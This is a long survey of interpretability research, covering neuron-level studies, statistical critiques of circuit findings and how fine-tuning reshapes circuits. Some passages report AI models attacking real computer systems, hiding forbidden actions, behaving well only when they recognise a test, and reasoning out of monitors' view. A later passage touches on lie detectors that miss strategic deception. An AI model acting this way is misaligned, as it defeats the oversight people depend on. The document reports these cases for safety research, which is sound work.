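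Suppose that the model guarding the password in Box F has refused every unauthorised request in 10,000 test conversations. It may be checking whether the user has clearance, or it may refuse whenever a question contains the word "password". If all the test questions contained that word, both explanations predict the same refusals. But under the second, the model would reveal the password to an unauthorised user who asked it to spell the contents of Box F backwards. Testers will discover this only if they think of such a request, whereas someone who knew what triggers the refusal could predict the leak without trying it. Reverse engineers therefore hold that only a mechanism supports predictions about untested inputs, because past behaviour is a guide to new inputs only as far as they resemble the old ones. Since the password could also leak by other routes, they want to decompose the whole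 model, not just the part that seems relevant.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended this ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, after Google DeepMind's interpretability team had publicly given it up as a goal. Gao accepts that more modest work may pay off sooner, but argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to find out what is going on in a model, as a debugger does for a program. As evidence of progress, Gao points to circuits that are both simpler and more rigorously faithful than earlier ones, including those from OpenAI's work on circuit sparsity. That work trains models in which most of the weights are zero, so that each behaviour depends on few connections. This limits its use for studying fine-tuned Qwen or Llama models, which were not trained this way.

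For ordinary models, the obstacle has been finding the right parts. *Towards Monosemanticity* argues that the neuron, the most natural candidate, is a poor unit for human understanding because so many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. The median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were supposed to supply better units, but Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that they leave out much of the model. Replacing the activations at a single layer with a leading SAE's reconstruction typically reduced the model's next-token prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit of SAE features requires reconstructions at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

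### The return to single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire gave reverse engineers unexpected encouragement by arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He had helped find the original evidence against interpreting neurons individually, in the image model InceptionV1. One well-known neuron there responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The accepted explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. According to a news report (Newsroom America, 2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

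In another well-known circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague had thought this stored "car" for later layers to read back, but Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads the combination. The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons, but when Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated ones.

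Cammarata explains most of the remaining apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that first detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then also detected "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think its triggers were unrelated.

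Cammarata also audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, because results from an image model don't establish that language models work the same way. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audit treated each sign, or "pole", separately. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job; a looser standard for "related" makes the network look cleaner. In *David Africa's Shortform*, Africa (2026) summarises the essay's further evidence that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons, but calls the most optimistic reading of it highly speculative.

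*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tested these ideas more rigorously on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its MLP units, the "experts", on each token. The study listed three ways neurons could have proved intractable: they might have had no identifiable roles of their own, they might have fired strongly on too wide a range of inputs for any short description, or their descriptions might have been too vague to predict when they would fire.

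To see how many activations matter, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which parts of the model drive each neuron and which parts use its output, and grouped the neuron's firings by role. Most neurons had one role or one that far outweighed the others. AI agents also experimented on neurons and described them in words. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. A simulation based on the description repaired 73% as much of the damage from ablating the neuron as the best possible repair of this kind. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

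Some neurons have several unrelated roles, so Tigges and colleagues do not conclude that every neuron has a single meaning. The descriptions are most accurate when a neuron fires strongly.

At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as at what makes it fire. An MLP block's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

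$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\,w_i.$$

The activation $a_i(h)$ depends on the text, but the vector $w_i$ is fixed once training ends. A neuron therefore always writes in the same direction, or in the opposite one when its activation is negative. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 fires on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description based on what makes the neuron fire does not mention the name.

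Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They interpret the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which covers only concepts that are single tokens, so they could have missed mixtures involving a concept without its own token.

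These results would matter a good deal for research on fine-tuning. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found in January that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. Such a circuit consists of the model's own parts, so researchers don't have to train a transcoder or worry that a replacement model behaves differently from the original. Fine-tuning also leaves the set of neurons unchanged, so researchers can compare each neuron before and after. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, do this in audits of fine-tuned models.

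Understanding a single neuron is far from enough to explain a model's answer, because the output depends on many neurons together and on the attention heads, which none of these percentages cover. In response to Cammarata's essay, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, while Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Potts's description fits the essay better than it fits the two November studies, which made predictions that could have failed.

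### Explanations as estimates

Statistical critics point out that the circuit researchers offer as an explanation depends on their choice of prompts, method of corrupting those prompts, performance measure and threshold. The circuit is an estimate, like an opinion poll result, and a different sample could have produced a different circuit. Barez and colleagues describe a growing demand for interpretability research to produce claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could prove wrong. Lin and Liu's audit suggests that common practice is far from that standard.

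The invented circuit that kept an accuracy of 0.72 when everything outside it was ablated shows what a report of uncertainty would add. If the researchers used $n = 200$ prompts, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{200}} \approx 0.032,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.78. A rival circuit with an accuracy of 0.75 might be no better. The interval covers only the luck of the draw among similar prompts, however. To find out whether the circuit itself is stable, researchers would draw many new samples from their prompts, repeat the whole search on each, and report how often each component appears. A head that turns up in 98% of the searches deserves more confidence than one that turns up in 55%.

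Comparisons with random parts need the same care, since a single random set may happen to contain something important or nothing at all. Researchers can draw $N$ matched random sets and count the number, $k$, whose removal does at least as much damage as removing the circuit. The p-value, roughly the chance that a random set would look this important, is

$$\frac{k+1}{N+1}.$$

If 4 of 999 random sets do as much damage as the set being tested, the p-value is 0.005. If researchers test each of the 1,188 heads and blocks of Qwen3 4B separately and accept every result with a p-value below 0.05, they should expect about 59 false discoveries if no component matters. They need a stricter threshold or a second set of prompts to check the components they found.

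Statistical critics also want researchers to name rival explanations before collecting evidence. For example, only longer lists properly tested the position account of the Box F task against its rivals. Some rivals are more basic, such as the possibility that a method finds equally convincing circuits in a network with random weights, or that two methods find different circuits that fit equally well.

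The neuron studies would benefit from this kind of scrutiny. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report is for telling a neuron's passages from random text. A description of a neuron for Colorado could pass that test easily, because random passages are seldom about anything similar, whereas passages about Utah would be harder to tell apart. Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% would also be more informative with a confidence interval. If they had found 3 mixed cases in a sample of 300, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

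The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) posed a sharper challenge in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by testing whether the sparsity result holds in other models. The researcher measured the smallest share of neurons that each of 23 open models must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Goodfire study, that share was 7.8%, or 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. In the Gemma 3 family, it was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest. The share also fell with model size in the three other families of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token. The Goodfire figure is therefore a poor guide to the small dense models that most research on fine-tuned reasoning uses.

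But this does not make small models harder to understand than large ones. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so explaining a single prediction of the small model requires describing far fewer parts. The measurements may also overstate how many neurons carry information, because they use zero ablation. Repeating the comparison with mean ablation would show how much this matters.

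The choice of text raises a different problem. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to Goodfire by returning to the original aim of reverse-engineering models, which was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron's description may be accurate on ordinary text but wrong on the rare prompts that produce such behaviour. If so, the predictions that reverse engineers promise for untested inputs would fail where they are most valuable.

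Reverse engineers can answer some of these criticisms. Cammarata included an overall score for cleanliness mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and warns against relying on it too heavily. On this view, researchers should study neurons and circuits case by case and test each explanation with rapid experiments, much as biologists study cells without a single measure of how well they understand them. Some evidence is also hard to attribute to a lucky sample. An agent that can write text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens has probably identified something true about that neuron. The statistical critic can accept this and still ask how many neurons the agents tried and how many attempts failed.

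### Judging by results

Pragmatists think both other camps can spend years on questions whose answers make no difference to safety. Google DeepMind's team set out this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 1 December 2025). Over the previous year, the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They were disappointed with what ambitious work had achieved, including their own. They say most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. Another problem is that when researchers remove part of a model, other parts compensate, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret.

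The team changed its mind largely because of its experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 working on them, hoping to find a readable description of any activation, and measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been a major success, but when the scores improved, nobody could say what researchers could now do that they couldn't do before.

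In 2025 the team reported practical tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would be more robust than an ordinary probe, and so would generalise better to data unlike its training data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). They were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features for whether a model knows facts about a person or place. When researchers already knew what they wanted to study, building a dataset for it worked better. The team cut back its work on SAEs because the benefits did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

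Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend that each project have a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a real safety goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, probing or steering, and using more complex ones only when these fail.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The intervention restored some of the test's value even though nobody understood in detail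 what was happening inside the model.

Steering may cause bad behaviour as well as reveal it, so statistical critics can fairly question what the 8% measures. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Controls that steer with other vectors of the same length would help separate the two possibilities. Task results are also estimates, and a method that performs best on one model and one set of prompts may have done so by chance.

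Reverse engineers object that practical contests select the wrong work. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, researchers who study a model's internals have to compete with methods that only read text and don't carry the same burdens. The work that wins the comparison survives, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The paper's example is the natural language autoencoder. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence of the description, and the system may describe thoughts that the model never had, so it is also unreliable as a monitor.

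One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the planning behind it, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and that a plan required to produce useful results within ten years might have ruled out both. Another replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from smaller steps. Nanda and colleagues leave room for ambitious research as one approach among several, provided that it is also judged by its performance on tasks and not by its reconstruction error. The tasks can test understanding, for example by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. Reverse engineers also say that knowing a mechanism should make such predictions possible, so the two camps are closer on this point than their names suggest. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*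 agrees with the pragmatists that progress has to be grounded in actual behaviour and data, but argues that each camp is missing something.

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly focused on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new research that describes what a model is thinking at other levels of detail. The announcement came ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their encouraging results on neurons, which were evidently not enough to keep full decomposition at the centre of the team's work.

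Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Reading the chain of thought may no longer tell them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The pragmatists advise starting with simple methods, and reading the chain of thought is one of them. As models write down less of their reasoning, this method becomes weaker and examining their internals could add more.

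### What would change minds

How to divide researchers' time between these approaches is partly a matter of judgement, but the three camps also disagree about facts, including how much of a behaviour depends on parts that nobody can yet describe. Even a 2.9% rise in average loss could matter, because one bad step can ruin a long calculation. If ablation lowered the chance of getting each step right from 100% to 99%, a solution of 100 steps would succeed only 37% of the time, assuming that the model never corrected itself. To test how much the undescribed parts matter, researchers could give a small fine-tuned model problems with many steps while keeping only the activations that their descriptions cover. If the model still solved the problems, and the descriptions also predicted its mistakes, pragmatists would have less reason to think complete reverse engineering out of reach. If it could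 no longer reason through them, reverse engineers would have to accept that their descriptions omit something necessary for reasoning.

The camps also disagree about whether there is one mechanism to find. Separate teams could analyse the same behaviour independently, using different prompts and methods. If they kept finding the same parts, and their explanation beat rivals they had named in advance, statistical critics could treat it as more than one analyst's interpretation. If they found several incompatible explanations that fitted equally well, reverse engineers could no longer claim to have identified a single mechanism. Pragmatists might not mind, as long as one of the explanations let them control the behaviour reliably.

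Reverse engineers and pragmatists also disagree about whether predicting a fine-tuned model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt requires understanding its mechanism. They could settle this with a forecasting contest. One team would use a mechanistic account of the model, while the other would have the same amount of time but only transcripts and probes. If the first team won regularly, especially on prompts unlike those used to build the account, pragmatists would have a reason to invest in deeper understanding. If the second team did just as well, reverse engineers could no longer claim that only a mechanism supports such predictions.

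Pragmatists assume that success on a proxy task carries over to the real problem. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector that catches only a model's explicit decisions to lie could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Researchers can test the assumption by taking a method that found deliberately planted flaws and trying it on flaws that arose in ordinary training, or on the next generation of models. Repeated failures in these tests would undercut the practical case for partial readings.

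## Fine-tuning on a narrow task: the same circuit or a new one?

Researchers can apply much of what they learn from a base model to the many models fine-tuned from it if those models solve tasks with circuits the base model already had. If fine-tuning builds new circuits, researchers have to start again with each model. Most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuned models reuse existing heads and blocks, but researchers disagree about how much the connections between them change.

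Jain, Kirk and colleagues gave an early answer in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). They ran controlled experiments on transformers made with tracr, a library that compiles a program into a transformer's weights. Researchers therefore know the model's mechanism before fine-tuning and can check whether it survives. According to Prakash and colleagues, the main finding was that fine-tuning rarely alters the capabilities a model already has. But compiled transformers are much simpler than ordinary language models, so Prakash and colleagues investigated the question in Llama-7B, a base model from Meta.

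### The 72-head circuit

The Box F prompts come from this study. Each prompt lists seven boxes, labelled with random letters, and the object in each one. It then asks what one of the boxes contains, so guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14. The objects never move. The list names each object before its box, but the question names the box first, so the model cannot answer by finding matching text and copying what follows.

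Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions: Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations shared by users; Goat-7B, trained on synthetic arithmetic with LoRA; and FLoat-7B, trained on the same arithmetic with full fine-tuning. Training on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 0.66 to 0.82, even though the arithmetic had nothing to do with boxes.

To find the circuit in Llama-7B, the researchers used path patching on 300 prompts. They started with the heads that most directly affect the answer, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on. They kept 90 heads and pruned those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance. That left 72 heads in four groups, which act in this order:

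| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The box's label in the list | Attend to the words about that box |
| Position detectors | 20 | The same label in the question | Find the position of the box's object in the list |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token | Pass that position on |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token | Attend to the object in that position and copy it to the output |

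The total counts a head once for each place where it acts, so a few heads appear in more than one group. Prakash and colleagues inferred the heads' roles by copying their outputs between prompts. All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters carried its position. They could not establish what the structure readers pass on and named them after the words they attend to.

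They then ran the same 72 heads in all four models, mean-ablating every other head:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

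Random circuits of the same size scored 0.01 or less in every model, so the 72 heads still matter after fine-tuning. But a faithfulness of 0.88 is weaker evidence about what fine-tuning changed than it seems, because it compares the circuit's accuracy with the whole model's, and the base model already had most of that accuracy. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 0.16. In Goat-7B, the circuit alone scores 0.07 more than the base model, which is 44% of the improvement, and in FLoat-7B the figure is about 38%. The rest depends on heads outside the circuit. Even the circuit's improvement may not come from its heads, because the researchers left every MLP block switched on, and fine-tuning may have changed those blocks too.

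### The extra heads

Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B and found a circuit of 175 heads in each. They concluded that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit, which seems to conflict with the title of their paper, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They reconcile the two by showing that the larger circuits have the same four groups of heads, and that the groups whose roles they could identify do the same jobs as before fine-tuning.

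Part of the growth from 72 to 175 heads comes from how many heads the researchers chose to keep before pruning. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't show where a circuit ends, so they had to pick a cutoff. They kept 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in each of the arithmetic-tuned models. Pruning then removed 18 heads from the first circuit and 25 from each of the others. If they had also started with 200 heads in Llama-7B, its circuit might have been much larger.

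When Prakash and colleagues ran the 175 heads of Goat-7B's circuit in the original Llama-7B and ablated the rest, accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for both the full model and Llama-7B's own 72-head circuit. This suggests that at least some of the extra heads could already help with the task before any fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the 175-head circuit outperforms the full model because ablation removes heads that work against the right answer. If so, one effect of arithmetic training may have been to weaken those heads' influence.

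Prakash and colleagues describe the larger circuits as roughly supersets of the base circuit, but each contains only 54 of the base circuit's 72 heads. The missing heads may have lost their role or only dropped below the cut-off. The head counts fit a change in how strongly existing heads contribute better than the creation of new mechanisms.

### Copying activations between models

Prakash and colleagues also introduced cross-model activation patching to find out which step of the mechanism had improved. This method copies an activation from one model into another while both process the same prompt. For example, they ran Goat-7B and Llama-7B on the same list of boxes, then replaced the outputs of Llama-7B's value fetchers with those of the same heads in Goat-7B.

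This raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Patching the position transmitters also improved accuracy substantially. If fine-tuning had changed the directions in which the heads encode information, Llama-7B's later layers could not have used the copied outputs correctly. The improvements are therefore good evidence that the two models still represent positions and objects in compatible ways.

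The patching result is weaker evidence that the value fetchers themselves improved. A patched activation includes the effects of every earlier step in the donor model. Value fetchers act late and carry the answer itself, so copying their activations from a more accurate model should improve the answers even if all the useful changes occurred in earlier layers. The transmitters' result suggests that some of them occurred there. To test whether the value fetchers also improved, researchers could give Goat-7B's value fetchers the inputs they would receive in Llama-7B and measure how much of the improvement remains.

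### Tasks the base model does badly

Llama-7B could already solve two thirds of the box problems, and nobody had fine-tuned the other models on boxes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that reuse of the same circuit is unsurprising under these conditions. They instead fine-tuned models directly on each of five kinds of mathematical problem that base models do badly. Most of their experiments used Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction within 300, and from 16% to 92% on continuing number sequences.

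The researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit at the start and at ten checkpoints during training, keeping the 5% of connections with the highest scores. They then counted the nodes (heads and blocks) and edges (connections) that entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next. If the first circuit has $N$ nodes (or edges) and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the numbers that changed in each of $n$ steps, the change rate is the average number of changes per step as a share of $N$:

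$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{nN}.$$

In three of the tasks, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The changes became smaller as training went on. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning creates new circuits mainly by reconnecting existing components.

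Some of the difference between nodes and edges comes from how the researchers count changes. A head with 20 connections in the circuit can lose 19 of them and still count as an unchanged node. An edge close to the 5% cut-off can leave the circuit and return after tiny changes in its score, and both moves count as changes. Repeating the search on new samples of problems at a single checkpoint would show how much change occurs without any training. But when the researchers altered the problems, they found that their circuits stayed much more stable than those of a randomly initialised network, so the edges are not just noise.

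A more basic difficulty is that the circuits before and after training do not produce the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues found faithful circuits even before fine-tuning, because they scored each circuit on how well it reproduced the model's output, right or wrong. At 18% accuracy, a faithful circuit mostly reproduces mistakes. Its edges may change because the model now calculates answers it previously guessed. Prakash and colleagues, by contrast, compared models that could all do the task reasonably well. Both groups found that the components stay largely the same. They disagree mainly over whether new connections between old components make a new circuit.

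The model's starting ability does not fully explain how much its circuits change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B by adding up the change in every connection's measured effect, which avoids a sharp cut-off. The circuits shifted substantially during supervised fine-tuning, even on a task the model had mastered from the start. Attention heads changed much more than MLP blocks, but attention circuits also differed more between two random samples of the same data, so part of their change may be sampling error. The training method also matters. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base circuit than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, when each was measured at its best performance on the new task.

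### Old heads in a new setting

Fine-tuning can also leave a circuit in place and change when the model uses it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." They restored the outputs of eight attention heads to the values they had without the hint. In three of five models, this reversed 69 to 92% of the switched answers, while restoring random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

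To test whether fine-tuning had built the behaviour into these heads, the researchers copied weights instead of activations, replacing the heads' query and output weights in a fine-tuned model with those of its base model. The model followed hints about as often as before. They also fine-tuned the base model of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. In chat format, it then followed hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Eight heads from Meta's own fine-tuned Llama accounted for 54 to 73% of the switches.

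The weight-copying test rules out the copied weights as the source of the difference but not the rest of the model, because the copied heads still receive inputs from layers that fine-tuning has changed. Gupta and colleagues traced much of a later change to attention. When they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, each checkpoint's response to suggested answers moved 61 to 73% of the way towards the other's. Attention patterns determine which positions a head reads from, so changing them could alter the edges in an analysis like Wang and colleagues' without adding components.

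### Using circuits to guide fine-tuning

If researchers have found the parts of a model that matter for a task, concentrating training on those parts should work better than concentrating it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested this with CircuitLoRA. They compared the circuits before and after fine-tuning, picked the five layers whose edges had changed most, and trained a fresh copy of the model with a LoRA rank of 32 in those layers and 8 in the others. On addition and subtraction within 300, CircuitLoRA reached 82.7% accuracy. Ordinary LoRA reached 80.5% with more than twice as many trainable parameters, and a version that gave the higher rank to five random layers reached 77.5%. CircuitLoRA's advantage over the random-layer version was 10.5 percentage points on number sequences but only 0.5 on multiplication and division.

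The random-layer comparison supports the claim that these layers matter for learning. It is less clear how much of CircuitLoRA's improvement over ordinary LoRA comes from the choice of layers, because the method also used different learning rates in those layers. CircuitLoRA also needs the circuit of an already fine-tuned model, so the first round of fine-tuning is still necessary.

Wang and colleagues also tried two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. The combined circuits for addition/subtraction and multiplication/division shared 69 of their 100 strongest edges with the circuit for the two-step task. The two separate circuits already shared 51 with each other. Choosing layers from the combined circuit gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for random layers. These results suggest that the two-step task uses some of the same connections, but without a test that overwrites the intermediate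 16, they don't show that the model first calculates 16 and then multiplies it by 45.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to remove the need for hindsight by predicting which components will matter after fine-tuning. They first run a trial fine-tune on 1% of the data, at 1% of the usual learning rate. If this changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta\theta$, they assume that full training will continue in the same direction for about $K$ times the distance. They estimate a component's future effect $E_{\text{after}}$ from its present effect $E_{\text{now}}$ as

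$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E_{\text{now}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta,$$

where $S$ is the rate at which the effect changes as the weights change. In an invented case with a single weight, suppose that the present effect is 1, $K\Delta\theta$ is 0.5, and $S$ rises from 2 to 4 along the way. The predicted effect is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The researchers average the result over ten values of $K$.

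They then fine-tuned only the 20% of Mistral-7B's weights that ranked highest. On arithmetic, the predicted ranking gave 98.8% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for a ranking from the untuned model and 43.8% for a random choice. On logic problems, the ranking from the untuned model did no better than a random one (87.5% and 88.3%), which supports the warning in *Navigating by Old Maps* that a circuit found before training can mislead. However, full fine-tuning scored only 15.7% on arithmetic, barely above the one in seven expected from guessing. Training evidently went badly wrong in that comparison, so the large gains may partly reflect more stable training.

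The predictions were only partly right. On four tasks, the 50 components predicted to matter most overlapped by 28 to 36% with the top 50 in a fully fine-tuned model, compared with 18 to 24% for rankings from the untuned model. Chen, Zhu and Wang report that the top ten components account for nearly 90% of the total estimated effect, so mistakes further down the list may matter little, but the overlap figures don't show whether the top ten are correct. They also chose the range of $K$ for each task by comparing predictions with a fully fine-tuned model, which reintroduces some of the hindsight the method is meant to avoid. An alternative is to estimate $K$ with a probe learned from the same kind of comparison.

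Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, applied the idea to written reasoning. They compared correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems and looked for the word at which the model went wrong. In one problem, the solution had reached "6 girls were absent, but". Continuing with "no" led to a wrong answer, and continuing with "the" led to the right one. The researchers searched for heads and neurons that favour the better word when their output doubles, then trained only those components for 50 steps. As a comparison, they ran the same training without restricting it to the selected components:

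| Model | Before | Selected components | Any component | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.411 | 0.525 | 0.532 | 0.579 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.739 | 0.794 | 0.806 | 0.746 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.807 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.850 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.742 | 0.786 | 0.784 | 0.797 |

The method clearly improves accuracy, but restricting training to selected components does not account for the gain. The restriction raised accuracy slightly in two models and lowered it slightly in the other two, and these differences were about as small as the variation between training runs. It did not noticeably protect other abilities in these runs either, since scores on the general benchmarks fell by at most 0.6 points with or without it. The choice of word mattered more, with higher accuracy in every comparison when the researchers used the word that changed the outcome rather than the first word on which the two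 solutions differed. When they used the first differing word, the restriction did seem to protect some knowledge. Gemma 2 9B lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, after unrestricted training but only 0.4 after restricted training. The paper does not compare the selected components with a random selection of the same number, which could show whether the selected ones are special.

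### Which claims the studies support

Prakash and colleagues have the strongest case. Their 72 heads support a location claim in all four models, and the swaps between prompts support a mechanism claim about how most of those heads handle lists of seven boxes. Later tests on longer lists limit the mechanism claim, and the structure readers remain unexplained. Jain and colleagues' experiments can also support mechanism claims, but about transformers whose mechanisms were known from the start.

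Wang and colleagues' comparison with random layers supports a location claim about layers. Their edge counts are evidence of where connections change, but not of what information those connections carry. Gupta and colleagues' results also support a location claim, about the heads that make models follow hints in multiple-choice tests. Chen, Zhu and Wang predict location with partial success. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* does not yet establish even a location claim for the components it selects.

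None of the studies traces a model's intermediate results through a multi-step problem, so they don't support a claim about reasoning. They don't support a safety claim either. Prakash and colleagues suggest that responsibly developed base models could greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behaviour, but their evidence is that arithmetic training preserved the way a model looks up which object is in a box. Fine-tuning aimed at a dangerous behaviour could reuse every attention head in a harmless base model and still produce a harmful model.

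## Training a model to reason at length: new heads or better use of old ones?

The models in the box task answered with one word, but a model trained to reason at length may write thousands, trying several approaches and checking its own steps. Such training might have to create new mechanisms. Park and colleagues argue that it does, because they find attention heads that join the reasoning circuit only after fine-tuning. But other groups have found that a base model can produce much of the same reasoning once researchers add a few vectors to its activations.

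### How Park and colleagues identify new heads

Park and colleagues used the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math as baselines and compared them with the models of the same sizes that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They also trained the smaller baseline with SFT on worked solutions and with GRPO.

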